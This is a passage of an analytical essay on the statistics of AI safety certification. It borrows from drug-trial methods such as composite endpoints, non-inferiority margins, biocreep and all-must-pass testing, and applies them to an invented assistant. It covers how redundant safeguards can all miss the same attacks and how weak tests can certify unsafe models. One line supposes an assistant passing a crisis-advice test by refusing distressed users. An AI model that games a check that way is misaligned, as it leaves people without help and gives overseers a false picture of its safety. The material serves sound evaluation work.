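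DREAM did have a secondary composite that included heart failure and six other cardiovascular outcomes. RxFiles' *Dream QandA*, a summary of the trial, gives the composite's hazard ratio as 1.37, with a 95 percent interval from 0.97 to 1.94, so the increase was not statistically significant. For heart failure alone, the ratio was 7.03 and the increase was significant. None of the other six outcomes differed significantly between the groups, and including them diluted the increase in heart failure.

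An interim analysis of another rosiglitazone trial showed a similar pattern. *The Blow Up* reports that 217 patients on the drug and 202 in the control group were hospitalised for or died from cardiovascular causes. That difference was not significant (hazard ratio 1.08), but heart failure rose significantly.

Dilution is a particular danger when researchers are looking for harm. Schachtman Law's *Gatekeeping the Lumpers and Splitters*, a lawyer's review of the medical literature, points out that a drug that improves diabetes may reduce many of its complications, whereas a toxic effect may increase only one. The same may well be true of AI systems, where training that improves a model's general caution could reduce many failures while a newly connected tool could create a single dangerous one.

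### Absolute caps and comparisons

These clinical trials compare one group with another. A safety certificate can instead set an absolute cap, L, on the share of tasks in which an AI system fails in any of several ways. Every task with a particular failure is also a task with at least one failure, so

pₖ ≤ U ≤ L

for every kind of failure k. If the upper confidence bound on U is below 1 percent, then each separate failure rate on those tasks is below 1 percent at the same confidence, with no adjustment for multiplicity. This holds even if the test stops each task at the first failure, because the task has already counted.

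The protection covers only failures that testers look for on the same tasks. The invented assistant faced a separate set of prompts for each metric, so pooling its results would only give the average again. For an absolute cap to protect every metric, each task would have to give the assistant a realistic chance to fail in all four ways. An agent task can easily combine a planted instruction with a chance to give a false report, but a conversation with someone in crisis rarely includes a chance to help build a weapon.

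An absolute cap can also be stricter than the certifier intends. Suppose an assistant has a failure rate of 0.5 percent on each of four metrics and never fails in two ways on the same task. It meets a 1 percent limit on every metric but breaks a 1 percent cap on tasks with any failure, because 2 percent of its tasks contain one. To accept every system that meets the four limits, the certifier would have to raise the cap to 4 percent. A system could then fail 4 percent of the time on one metric alone, just as it could under the averaged rule.

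A single cap also doesn't suit failures that need different limits. If the certifier will accept help with weapons in only 0.1 percent of tasks, a 1 percent cap on combined failures could allow ten times that rate. Lowering the cap to 0.1 percent would impose the weapons limit on every other failure as well. The weapons metric therefore needs its own limit, even if the certificate also caps combined failures.

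A comparison with an earlier version gives much weaker protection. In this invented example, the figures are true rates per 1,000 tasks, every task allows both failures, and no task contains both:

| Failure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | 1 | 6 |
| Dangerous advice to people in crisis | 22 | 10 |
| Either failure | 23 | 16 |

The composite fell by 30 percent while help with weapons rose sixfold. A rule that the new version must be no worse than the old one on the composite would allow help with weapons to reach 23 per 1,000 if dangerous crisis advice disappeared. The rule limits each type of failure only to the old version's total failure rate, so the limit is high if the old version was bad.

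Adding another kind of failure can't lower the share of tasks with any failure, so it never helps a system pass an absolute cap. But it can turn a bad comparison result into a good one if the failure is common and the new version has reduced it. FDA's 2008 limit of 1.8 for new diabetes drugs applied to a ratio between two groups, so a drug that caused more strokes could in principle have met it by causing fewer heart attacks.

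EMEA considered trials meant to show that one treatment is no worse than another hard to interpret if some components of the composite outcome get worse. It suggested that researchers work out before the trial how large an increase in risk the results could rule out for the more serious components. Ferreira-González and colleagues report that in one trial irbesartan, another blood pressure drug, reduced a composite of kidney damage and death by 24 percent compared with amlodipine. Deaths were 5 percent higher with irbesartan, and the 95 percent interval ran from a 22 percent reduction to a 42 percent increase. The trial therefore showed a clear benefit on the composite but could not rule out a large rise in deaths.

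### Ranking harms with the win ratio

Statisticians have tried to make composites reflect the severity of each event. One such method is the win ratio, which Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed in 2012 and which FDA cites as an option when endpoints can be ranked by importance. In its simplest form, the method compares every patient in the treatment group with every patient in the control group. If only one of the two died, or one died sooner, that patient loses. If death doesn't separate them, the comparison moves to the next most serious event, and so on. Pairs that are still equal at the end count as ties. The win ratio is the number of pairs the treatment group wins divided by the number it loses, so a value above 1 favours the treatment.

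This corrects the omission in RENAAL's first-event count. A patient whose creatinine doubled and who later died would lose to a survivor because of the death, even though the doubling came first.

Ranking the failures does much less for rare, severe events. With 1,000 tasks for each of the two versions in the example, there are a million possible pairs. They are compared first on help with weapons, where the new version wins 994 pairs and loses 5,994. In almost all the other pairs, neither version helps with weapons, so they are compared on crisis advice, where the new version wins 21,648 and loses 9,770. In total it wins 22,642 and loses 15,764, for a win ratio of 1.44. Dividing the old version's composite by the new version's, 23 by 16, also gives 1.44. The ranking made almost no difference because the more serious failure rarely occurred.

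The POISE results also suggest that ranking death first would not have been enough to reveal the extra deaths. If strokes rank second and heart attacks third, the win ratio is about 1.01, very slightly in favour of metoprolol. This calculation ignores the timing of events and assumes that nobody had more than one, which is surely wrong for some patients.

Reporting wins and losses separately for each level would reveal the problem. For help with weapons, the win ratio is 994 to 5,994, or 0.17. But a certifier who acts on that figure is testing the weapons metric by itself. The ratio also only compares two versions, so it would be 1 if both helped with weapons in half of all tasks.

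## What do checks of two metrics or two models at a time miss?

The win ratio compares two versions of a system, and other safety checks also look at two things at a time. A tester may check how often two metrics or safeguards both fail on the same task, but this doesn't show how often three or more fail together. A developer may compare each new model only with the one it replaces, which can miss a slow decline over many releases.

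### When separate rates are not enough

If a certificate only requires each failure rate to stay under its own limit, testing each metric by itself is enough, whether or not the failures tend to occur together.

Overlaps matter when the requirement concerns a joint failure, an event defined over several metrics or safeguards. Examples are the cap on tasks with any failure and a limit on the share of attacks that get past all three redundant safeguards. The separate failure rates don't determine either figure. Four kinds of failure that each occur on just under 1 percent of tasks could together affect anywhere from just under 1 percent to almost 4 percent of tasks, depending on how much they overlap.

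For two kinds of failure, the overlap settles the question. If the failure rates are p₁ and p₂, and both failures occur on a share q₁₂ of tasks, then

share with any failure = p₁ + p₂ − q₁₂

because adding the two rates counts the shared tasks twice. For three kinds of failure, the formula becomes

share with any failure = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − q₁₂ − q₁₃ − q₂₃ + t

where t is the share of tasks with all three failures. Checks of pairs do not measure t.

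### Two systems with identical pairs

An example from Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, shows how much t can matter. Three failures each occur on 50 percent of tasks, and each pair of failures occurs together on 27 percent. Two very different systems fit this description:

| Tasks out of 100 with | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 27 | 4 |
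| Exactly one failure | 0 | 69 |
| Exactly two failures | 69 | 0 |
| All three failures | 4 | 27 |

In System A, each pair of failures occurs together on 27 tasks, 23 without the third failure and four with it. In System B, two failures never occur without the third, so every pair occurs together on the same 27 tasks. A tester who looked only at single failures and pairs could not tell the systems apart, however many tasks they ran. Yet System A fails in some way on 73 percent of tasks and System B on 96 percent. Li also shows that, with these rates and overlaps, the share of tasks with all three failures, t, can take any value from 4 percent, as in System A, to 27 percent, as in System B.

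If each failure is a safeguard missing an attack, the last row matters most. It shows that 4 percent of attacks get past all three safeguards in System A, compared with 27 percent in System B.

No certificate would allow failure rates of 50 percent, and at low rates pairwise checks closely bound the share of tasks with at least one failure. Suppose three types of failure each occur on 1 percent of tasks, and each pair occurs together on 0.2 percent. Then between 2.4 and 2.6 percent of tasks have at least one failure, a range narrow enough for most purposes. The share with all three can still be anything from zero to 0.2 percent.

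The uncertainty is therefore more serious for backups. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks, and any two of them both miss 1 percent, as they would if they failed independently. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three. The true figure could be 1 percent, because every attack that gets past two of the safeguards might also get past the third.

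When two steps tend to fail together, an agent that needs both fails less often than if the failures were independent, but a system that uses one as a backup for the other fails more often. Li gives the example of two steps that each fail 5 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.298 between their failures. The agent fails if either step fails, which happens in 8.3 percent of cases, compared with 9.75 percent under independence. The backup system fails only if both steps fail, which happens in 1.7 percent of cases, almost seven times the 0.25 percent expected under independence.

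Using a different model as the backup may not help. Li tested six open models on a two-step task, first classifying network traffic and then identifying the type of attack. On one dataset, the correlation between the steps' failures was 0.51 whether one model did both steps or two different models did one each. Some cases were hard for every model. On the other dataset, the correlation was close to zero either way, so a developer has to measure how much the failures overlap on the task in question.

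### Upper bounds and direct counts

With three or more types of failure, adding up the failure rates and subtracting every pairwise overlap gives a lower bound on the share of tasks with any failure, which is no use for a safety certificate. Suppose an agent fails in three ways on the same 1 percent of tasks and never fails otherwise. The three rates add up to 3 percent and so do the three overlaps, so the calculation gives zero instead of the true 1 percent.

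A valid upper bound subtracts fewer overlaps. It uses a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects every item without forming a loop. Three kinds of failure need two links, and four need three. For any such set of links,

share with any failure ≤ sum of the failure rates − sum of the linked overlaps

The proof adds the failures one at a time, each linked to one already included. A new failure raises the total only through tasks that had no failure before. Tasks it shares with the failure it is linked to are already counted, so it adds at most its own rate minus that overlap. In Li's example, the bound is 150 − 27 − 27 = 96 percent, which is the rate in System B. For three failures, no method can improve on this bound using only the individual failure rates and pairwise overlaps.

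In a real test, the tester has to use upper confidence bounds for the failure rates and lower confidence bounds for the overlaps. If all of these bounds hold at once with the stated confidence, the tester may choose the links with the largest overlaps after seeing the results. For backups, pairs give a different upper bound, because three safeguards can't all miss an attack more often than any two of them both miss it.

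Recording every outcome on the same tasks is simpler. The tester counts the tasks on which the joint failure occurs and calculates one upper confidence bound, as for a single metric. This works for any number of failures, whether the joint failure means that any of them occurs or that all of them do.

Li compared the two methods on the network traffic task. Each step was allowed a 5 percent error rate, so simple addition capped the share of cases with any error at 10 percent. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the direct count produced an average upper bound of 8.6 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for a bound computed from the separate rates and the overlap. The direct count gave the lower bound in all 12. But it needed enough data, and in an earlier test with 397 cases from one dataset and 109 from the other, its average bound was 12.4 percent, higher than the 10 percent from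 simple addition. These experiments had only two steps, so the results for three or more failures are supported only by proofs.

Neither method suits the invented assistant, which faced separate prompts for each metric, so the tester can only add the four rates.

### Safe under each disturbance, unsafe under both

Certificates for separate conditions may also not hold when those conditions occur together. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) proves that an action can be safe under each of two disturbances and unsafe when both occur. In the paper's example, an AI agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record attributes the score to a credit check, for which the policy allows approval up to 0.60. For a sanctions screening, the limit is 0.52. The record may have the wrong source, and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher. Approval is within the policy if only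 one of these errors occurs, but if both do, the true score could be 0.56 when the limit is 0.52.

- If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below the credit check's limit of 0.60.
- If only the source is wrong, the score of 0.46 is below the sanctions limit of 0.52.
- If both are wrong, the score could be 0.56 with a limit of 0.52, and the agent should not approve the transaction.

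Every recorded score above 0.42 and up to 0.50 has the same problem. Delattre and colleagues solve it by checking the highest plausible score against the limit for every plausible source. If any check fails, a person reviews the transaction.

Checking disturbances in pairs can miss a failure that happens only when three occur together. Suppose a score is 0.10 below its limit and each of three disturbances can raise it by 0.04. Any two leave it 0.02 below the limit, but all three push it 0.02 above. Similarly, a tester who varied the language, the tools and the length of the conversation one or two at a time could pass an assistant that fails when all three change. Delattre and colleagues did not measure how common such gaps are in deployed systems. A certificate should still state which combinations of conditions it covers, because separate tests do not establish that the combinations are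 safe.

### Comparing each release with the last

A developer may certify a new model by showing that it is not much worse than the previous one. Drug researchers run non-inferiority trials for a similar purpose. When a treatment already prevents death or serious harm, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. They choose a margin, M, which is the loss they want to rule out. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by M or more. For a failure rate, the new model passes if the upper confidence bound on

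new failure rate − old failure rate

is below M. For safety comparisons, EMA wants the margin to reflect an acceptable increase in risk, and it wants researchers to fix the margin in advance.

A drug can pass a non-inferiority trial even if the trial shows that it is worse than the old drug. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives an example in which the whole confidence interval for the difference between the drugs lies between zero and the margin, so the old drug is clearly better, but by less than the maximum difference allowed.

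One such loss may be acceptable, but losses can add up if each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial. Drug statisticians call this slow decline biocreep. Suppose a model fails 0.5 percent of the time, the certificate's limit is 1 percent, and each release is allowed to be up to 0.2 percentage points worse than the last. Three releases can raise the failure rate to almost 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 percent. The third exceeds the limit even though every release stayed within the margin. After k releases, the failure rate can approach the starting rate plus k times the margin, M.

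When each release is compared only with the one before it, a margin on the ratio of their failure rates compounds. If each release may fail up to 1.5 times as often as the last, two releases can raise the rate from 0.5 to 1.125 percent.

Sampling error slows this decline, because a release that is worse by exactly the margin passes only about 5 percent of the time if alpha is 5 percent. Smaller losses pass far more often. With 100,000 attempts on each model in every comparison, the chance of passing a release that is truly 0.1 points worse falls from 92 to 71 percent as the rate climbs from 0.5 to 1.1 percent. The chance that all six releases on that path pass is about 27 percent. More testing makes the decline more likely, and with unlimited attempts, a release that was 0.19 points worse would pass every time.

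Requiring each release to improve on something doesn't prevent the decline either. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated updates to diagnostic software, measuring the share of sick patients the software correctly identified and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either measure and better on at least one. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the rule compared each update only with the last approved version, this gradual decline, called biocreep, occurred consistently.

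Feng and colleagues designed that series to get worse, but they point out that a well-meaning manufacturer could produce a similar one by making its software simpler or cheaper.

### How common is biocreep?

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, found bio-creep rare in most of their simulations. Each simulated series consisted of a placebo-controlled trial followed by ten non-inferiority trials. When each drug's effect stayed constant, at most 6 percent of series led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in most settings none did. When the share of patients who could benefit shrank from trial to trial, the maximum rose to 16.3 percent.

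Those trials had protections that a comparison with the last model lacks. Each new drug had to keep at least half of the old drug's estimated advantage over placebo, and in the main simulations the comparator was the approved drug with the highest estimated effect. The new drugs' effectiveness also varied at random, so some were better than the old ones. When Everson-Stewart and Emerson ignored the uncertainty in the old drug's estimated effect, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 48 percent of series.

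Real trials also let through many treatments that are somewhat worse. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials. They assumed that 69 percent of new treatments were truly worse than the old ones, many of them only slightly. Under that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56 percent chance of being worse. When they assumed, more optimistically, that half were worse, the average chance was 36 percent. These figures depend on the assumptions and count even trivial losses, so they show that the margins are a weak filter, not that patients' care has declined.

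Medical devices may be a closer parallel to AI models, because manufacturers release them in generations. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found that comparisons of stents or heart valves from different manufacturers often allowed a relative margin above 1.5. It warns of biocreep when manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one.

Careless trials make the decline more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. An AI comparison could have the same flaw if the developer's service sent some of the new model's test prompts to the old model, because the two would then look more alike than they are.

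### A fixed limit or a fixed reference

Drug researchers try to prevent biocreep by tying each comparison to a fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. For an AI certificate, the simplest fixed reference is the limit itself. If certification requires evidence that each release's own failure rate is below 1 percent, the worst acceptable failure rate stays the same however many releases came before.

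A certifier could instead compare every release with the first certified model. If that model fails 0.5 percent of the time and the margin is 0.2 points, no acceptable release can fail more than 0.7 percent of the time. But this rule doesn't protect later improvements. If a later model failed only 0.1 percent of the time, its successor could still fail almost 0.7 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues saw this in a simulation where the software first improved and then alternately got worse and better. Comparing updates only with the original version performed about as badly as approving all of them. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every earlier approved version controlled biocreep in the simulation built to cause it.

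The certifier also has to retest the reference model on current prompts. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier protections against biocreep work only if the data distribution stays the same. Attackers change their methods, so a failure rate from last year's test may be far too low today. Even with fresh tests, the certifier needs a fixed limit as well as a fixed reference. If new attacks raise both models' failure rates to 2 percent, the new model is no worse than the reference, but both are at twice the limit.

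Comparing a release with its predecessor is still useful as an alarm. A jump from 0.1 to 0.6 percent stays within a 1 percent limit, but the developer should find out what caused it before the next release.

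## What does requiring every metric to pass guarantee?

Once every metric has a fixed limit, the certifier can apply the all-must-pass rule, also called the intersection-union test. The certifier tests each metric at level alpha, with the null hypothesis that its true failure rate is above its limit, and certifies the system only if every test rejects its null hypothesis. The null hypothesis for the whole certificate is the union of the separate ones, because it holds if the system breaks any requirement, such as the one for weapons or the one for crises. The results that earn a certificate are the intersection of the results that pass each test.

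*Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) proposed requiring every metric to pass when judging manufactured products. Its example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. Berger thought the test was too simple to be new, but could not find it in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control.

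### Why alpha stays whole

Suppose a system breaks the requirement on metric k. It can get a certificate only by passing every test, including the one on metric k. Therefore

P(certified) = P(passes every test) ≤ P(passes the test on metric k) ≤ alpha

The first inequality holds because passing several tests can't be more likely than passing one of them. The second follows from the definition of a level-alpha test. Every unsafe system breaks at least one requirement, so the proof covers all unsafe systems.

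The proof assumes nothing about how the results on different metrics are related. Suppose an assistant's true failure rate is just above the 1 percent limit on two metrics and zero on the rest. With 1,000 attempts per metric and at most four failures allowed, it passes each of those two tests about 2.9 percent of the time. It passes both about 0.08 percent of the time if the results are independent, and 2.9 percent if they always rise and fall together. Both rates are below an alpha of 5 percent. Not needing a joint model is useful in practice because a realistic one is hard to build for many measurements. Berger's fabric tests mixed counts with continuous measurements, some of them probably correlated, yet each property was fairly easy to test alone.

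The certifier doesn't have to divide alpha among the metrics because a system must pass every one to earn a certificate. A lucky pass on one metric leads to a certificate only if the system also passes all the others.

Berger also showed that the rule isn't needlessly strict, at least when each standard is a simple minimum or maximum, because the probability of false certification can approach alpha. It comes closest when one metric is just over its limit and all the others are excellent. In the example, it reaches only 2.9 percent because failures are counted in whole numbers.

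### The verdict on the invented assistant

The assistant may fail at most four times on each metric. It passes on weapons, planted instructions and false reports, but it fails the fourth metric because it gave dangerous advice to people in crisis 22 times. The authority therefore refuses to certify it, however good the other three results are. A certifier who presumed the assistant was safe would also refuse, because 22 failures are enough to reject that presumption.

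If the assistant had passed all four tests, the certificate would have supported the claim that every failure rate was at most 1 percent, but not the stronger claim that all four rates were at or below their upper confidence bounds. Each 95 percent bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being below the true rate, so the chance that at least one of four independent bounds is too low can reach about 19 percent.

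### Co-primary endpoints in practice

Drug regulators apply the same rule when a disease has several features that all matter. People with migraine often have nausea or sensitivity to light or sound as well as pain, and which is worst varies from person to person. Under one approach the FDA describes, a drug must increase both the share of patients free of pain two hours after a dose and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom.

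*Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, a 2007 report by a drug industry team (Offen, Chuang-Stein and colleagues), lists four endpoints that migraine trials once required: pain, nausea, sensitivity to light and sensitivity to sound. Using each patient's worst symptom reduces the four tests to two, but the trial no longer has to show an effect on each symptom separately.

Alzheimer's trials have commonly required improvement in both cognition and daily functioning, so raising memory test scores alone would not be enough. For glaucoma, Offen and colleagues list nine measurements of eye pressure, taken at three times of day in each of three weeks. Trials of combination vaccines need a successful result for each pathogen the vaccine targets, and often have ten or more co-primary measures of immune response.

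Regulators sometimes add a second endpoint to catch a misleading success on the first. Men with an enlarged prostate often get up at night to urinate, so a sleeping pill would probably improve their symptom scores without treating the prostate. Regulators therefore also required an improvement in urine flow. An AI certificate may need a similar check, because an assistant that refused to talk to people in distress would pass a test for dangerous crisis advice without helping them.

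### Two limits on one quantity

The rule also works when a single quantity has both a lower and an upper limit. A company that wants to sell a copy of an existing drug has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the copy delivers nearly the same amount of drug into the blood. Too little might not work, and too much might cause harm. According to *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem* (Brown, Hwang and Munk, 1997), regulators in the United States and Europe required the ratio between the two products to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

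The null hypothesis is that the ratio is 0.80 or less, or 1.25 or more. The company runs one test against each limit at an alpha of 5 percent and has to pass both. This procedure, known as two one-sided tests, is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio lies between the limits. A copy with an estimated ratio of 1.05 and an interval from 0.93 to 1.18 passes. A copy with the same estimate but an interval from 0.85 to 1.30 fails, because the trial has not ruled out a ratio above 1.25.

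The proof above caps the procedure's error rate at 5 percent, although the 90 percent interval can suggest a rate of 10 percent. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* discusses this confusion. Berger wants statisticians to stop describing the test by its interval, because the correspondence between test and interval doesn't hold for equivalence tests in general.

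### Is the rule too strict?

A system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit on every metric is acceptable, but it will almost never be certified. If it has a 5 percent chance of passing each of four independent tests, its chance of passing all four is about six in a million. Under the four-failure rule, the chance is below one in a million.

The rule can even be biased, in the statistical sense that some unacceptable systems pass more often than some acceptable ones. With 1,000 attempts per metric, an assistant that fails 0.9 percent of the time on all four metrics passes about nine times in a million. An assistant that fails 1.1 percent of the time on one metric and never on the others breaks a requirement, but passes about 1.5 percent of the time, some 1,700 times as often.

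The unacceptable assistant's chance of passing is still well below alpha. The acceptable one fails because 1,000 attempts are too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.9 percent from one of 1.1 percent. With 100,000 attempts per metric, the acceptable assistant would pass all four tests about four times in five. Perlman and Wu (1999), in *The Emperor's New Tests*, recommend the same remedy for an inconclusive bioequivalence trial, which is to collect more observations instead of inventing a new test.

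### Rules that pass more systems

Statisticians have nevertheless looked for rules that certify more good systems without exceeding alpha. A theorem by Erich Lehmann, which Berger applies to product testing, shows that under certain conditions the all-must-pass rule has the highest power of any rule in which a better result never causes a system to fail. Under those conditions, a more powerful rule must reject some systems that would have passed with worse results.

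A simple version for two independent metrics shows how this happens. The p-value for a metric is the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit. A metric passes if its p-value is 0.05 or less. The new rule divides the range from 0 to 0.5 into ten bands of width 0.05 and certifies a system whenever both p-values are in the same band. The all-must-pass rule certifies it only if both are in the lowest band.

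With enough attempts, a metric at or over its limit has at most a 5 percent chance of landing in any particular band, so it matches the other metric's band at most 5 percent of the time. The false certification rate stays within alpha, and every system has a better chance of passing than before.

The verdicts, however, make little sense. A system with two p-values of 0.48 is certified, although both observed failure rates are almost exactly at their limits. A system with p-values of 0.01 and 0.48 is refused a certificate, so a developer could lose the certificate by making the system safer on one metric.

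Perlman and Wu criticise tests of this kind that Berger published in 1989. With one of them, an evaluator can conclude that several true averages are all above zero even when every sample average is below zero. In safety certification, that would mean approving a system whose observed failure rate exceeded the limit on every metric. Perlman and Wu argue that a test should measure how strongly the data support a conclusion, and that a gain in statistical power can't justify a conclusion that the data contradict.

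Similar tests exist for bioequivalence. When measurements are very noisy, the standard procedure almost never passes a copy of a drug, even one identical to the original. Berger and Jason Hsu in 1996, and Brown and colleagues in 1997, constructed tests that pass more copies. When the standard error was 55 percent of the distance to the limit on a logarithmic scale, Brown and colleagues' test was almost twice as likely as the standard procedure to pass an identical copy. It offered negligible improvement when the standard error was below 40 percent of that distance or when the maximum power was already above 80 percent. Brown and colleagues say that well-designed studies often have errors that small.

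The drawback of this power is that the test can declare two drugs equivalent even when the estimated difference between them is outside the limits. Brown and colleagues admit that this could embarrass a statistician and offer a trimmed version of the test that avoids the problem.

Berger and Senn disagree about whether such tests are useful. Berger defends the theory and says that modified versions can remove the counterintuitive verdicts while keeping some of the extra power. Senn says a counterintuitive verdict could be rational if a regulator were willing to accept equivalence without any data and could get only one small study as further evidence. Only a very bad result should then change its mind. Senn could think of no realistic case like this and saw no haste at FDA to replace the standard test. For an AI certificate, his conditions would amount to presuming that the system is safe,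 so a certifier who presumes danger should keep the simpler rule.

### Proposals to relax alpha

Others would keep the separate tests but make each one easier to pass. Offen and colleagues worry that requiring success on every endpoint makes trials of effective drugs fail too often. They argue that the worst case in the proof is unrealistic, since few drugs have no effect on one endpoint and an enormous effect on all the others.

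One of their proposals limits the average probability of a false positive over several cases instead of the highest probability. With two endpoints, the drug could be ineffective on only the first, only the second, or both. A drug that is ineffective on both rarely passes both tests, so including that case lowers the average and allows a higher alpha on each endpoint. For four uncorrelated endpoints, the alpha on each rises from 2.5 to 8.2 percent.

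For an AI certificate with four independent metrics and an overall alpha of 5 percent, the same method would raise alpha on each metric to 15 percent. There are 15 ways for one or more metrics to be at the limit while the rest are perfect. The 11 that have at least two metrics at the limit bring the average chance of certification down to 5 percent. With 1,000 attempts per metric, a system could fail six times on each and still pass, instead of four. A system just over one limit and perfect on the other metrics would get a certificate about 13 percent of the time.

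The argument for averaging therefore depends on very uneven results being rare. That may be a reasonable assumption for a drug whose endpoints are related symptoms of one disease, but it is a poor one for AI systems. In Contreras's tests of 20 commercial models, the model with the best average gave safe answers to fewer than half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation.

The FDA rejects even small increases in the significance level, such as testing each co-primary endpoint at 0.06 or 0.07 when the target is 0.05, because a looser test could make it harder to interpret the drug's effect on each disease feature the agency considers critical. The same reasoning applies to safety requirements. Adding a test for false reports doesn't make weak evidence about help with weapons more acceptable.

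Participants at a 2004 workshop with the FDA raised two other objections. The first was that companies might add endpoints they expected to pass in order to earn a higher alpha on all of them. Offen and colleagues suggested allowing no adjustment for endpoints a company adds voluntarily, which would prevent this. The second was that a trial could succeed without a statistically significant result at the usual level on any endpoint. The team replied that moderately strong evidence on every endpoint adds up to strong evidence that a drug works. That may be true of the drug as a whole, but a safety certificate includes a separate claim about each metric. An assistant that failed six times on each of the four metrics would pass under the relaxed rule without meeting the original standard of evidence on any of them.

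Regulators can also offer narrower approvals. *Changes are still needed on multiple co-primary endpoints* (Chuang-Stein and Li, 2017) proposes different levels of claim for drugs that succeed on different endpoints. The FDA had already shown interest in this for fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. A drug that relieved only the pain could carry a claim for managing pain, while one that also improved other symptoms could carry a claim for treating the condition. An AI authority could similarly certify the invented assistant only for uses in which it would not advise people in crisis. That would make sense only if the developer could keep it out of such conversations. It would also give the assistant several ways to succeed, so the authority would have to allow for multiplicity.

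Dickson, Durrant and colleagues (2026) repeat the complaint in *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* that co-primary endpoints hold trials to an unfairly strict standard. They calculate that two endpoints with a correlation of 0.3 could each be tested at a two-sided alpha of 0.219 while keeping the chance of a false success at 2.5 percent. The 2.5 percent figure holds only if the drug has no effect on either endpoint. A drug that worked extremely well on one and not at all on the other would pass both tests about 11 percent of the time.

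Dickson and colleagues recommend a global statistical test, which averages the results. Each result is first converted to a z-score, the number of standard errors by which it differs from the null value in the favourable direction. For the invented assistant, the z-scores against the 1 percent limits are about 2.9, 2.5, 2.9 and −3.8. Their mean is 1.1, and the standard error of a mean of four independent z-scores is 0.5, so the combined score is 2.2. The p-value is about 0.013, so the assistant would pass despite its dangerous crisis advice. An average may be a sensible compromise for a rare disease with too few patients to test each endpoint adequately, but AI testers can usually run more attempts.

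### What the guarantee leaves out

The 5 percent cap limits each unsafe system's chance of being certified, not the share of certified systems that are unsafe. Suppose 1,000 systems apply, of which 900 are unsafe and 100 are safe. Each unsafe system is just over the limit on one metric and never fails on the others, while each safe system fails 0.2 percent of the time on every metric. With 1,000 attempts per metric, about 26 of the unsafe systems and 81 of the safe ones pass. Almost a quarter of the certificates go to unsafe systems, even though each unsafe system had less than a 3 percent chance of getting one. The cap also covers only one application, so a developer who can keep reapplying has more chances to pass by luck.

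The rule does not protect against failures that nobody measured. An assistant could pass all four tests and still reveal private information in every conversation. Passing each test separately also does not establish a low rate of joint failure, unless the authority also requires that.

A badly chosen limit is just as serious, because the test doesn't check whether the limit itself is safe. If 100,000 people in crisis ask the assistant for advice every day, a failure rate just under 1 percent means nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The assistant would still meet a 1 percent limit, and more testing would only confirm that it does.

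Finally, alpha is correct only if the test measures what it is supposed to. The FDA warns that the true error rate can be higher than planned if a test's assumptions are wrong. Suppose an assistant's failure rate in real use is just over 1 percent, but the test records only half that rate because the prompts are too easy or the grader misses half the failures. The assistant then passes that metric 44 percent of the time instead of 2.9 percent. If it never fails on the other three metrics, its chance of a false certificate is also 44 percent.

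## When must the permitted error rate be divided among tests?

If a certificate requires every metric to pass, alpha (the permitted error rate) does not need to be divided, because a system can earn the certificate in only one way. Alpha must be divided when a false positive on any one of several tests would be enough to earn the certificate. According to EMEA, running more tests raises the rate of false positives only if someone can pick the most favourable result. In its example, a treatment is tested separately in five groups of patients at an alpha of 2.5 percent. If the treatment does nothing but success in any one group would count, the chance of at least one false success is 12 percent.

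The FDA gives the example of a burn treatment that might close wounds faster or reduce scarring. Either benefit alone would matter to patients. A trial that accepts either one has two chances to succeed, so it needs a smaller alpha for each test.

AI certification can open extra routes in several ways:

- The developer has to pass only one of several test suites.
- The developer tests several versions of a model and submits whichever passes.
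- The developer repeats a failed test.
- The tester checks the results midway and stops if they are good enough.
- After the whole certificate fails, the authority makes separate claims for the metrics that passed.

Suppose a system's true failure rate is right at the limit, so that it has a 5 percent chance of passing any one test. In five independent tries, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. After 14 tries, it is more likely than not to have passed. The rule that allows four failures in 1,000 attempts is a little stricter than alpha requires, but five tries still raise the chance of passing from 2.9 to about 14 percent. The increase is smaller when test suites share prompts, because their results tend to agree.

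Checking midway also raises the chance of wrongly passing a system, though by less than a separate retest would, because the later result includes the earlier attempts. Suppose a tester checks one metric after 1,000 attempts and, if the system hasn't passed, again after 2,000. The system passes with four or fewer failures at the first check or 12 or fewer at the second. A system with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a 2.9 percent chance of meeting the first threshold and a 3.8 percent chance of meeting the second. Its chance of passing at either check is 5.6 percent, which exceeds an alpha of 5 percent even though each check alone stays below it.

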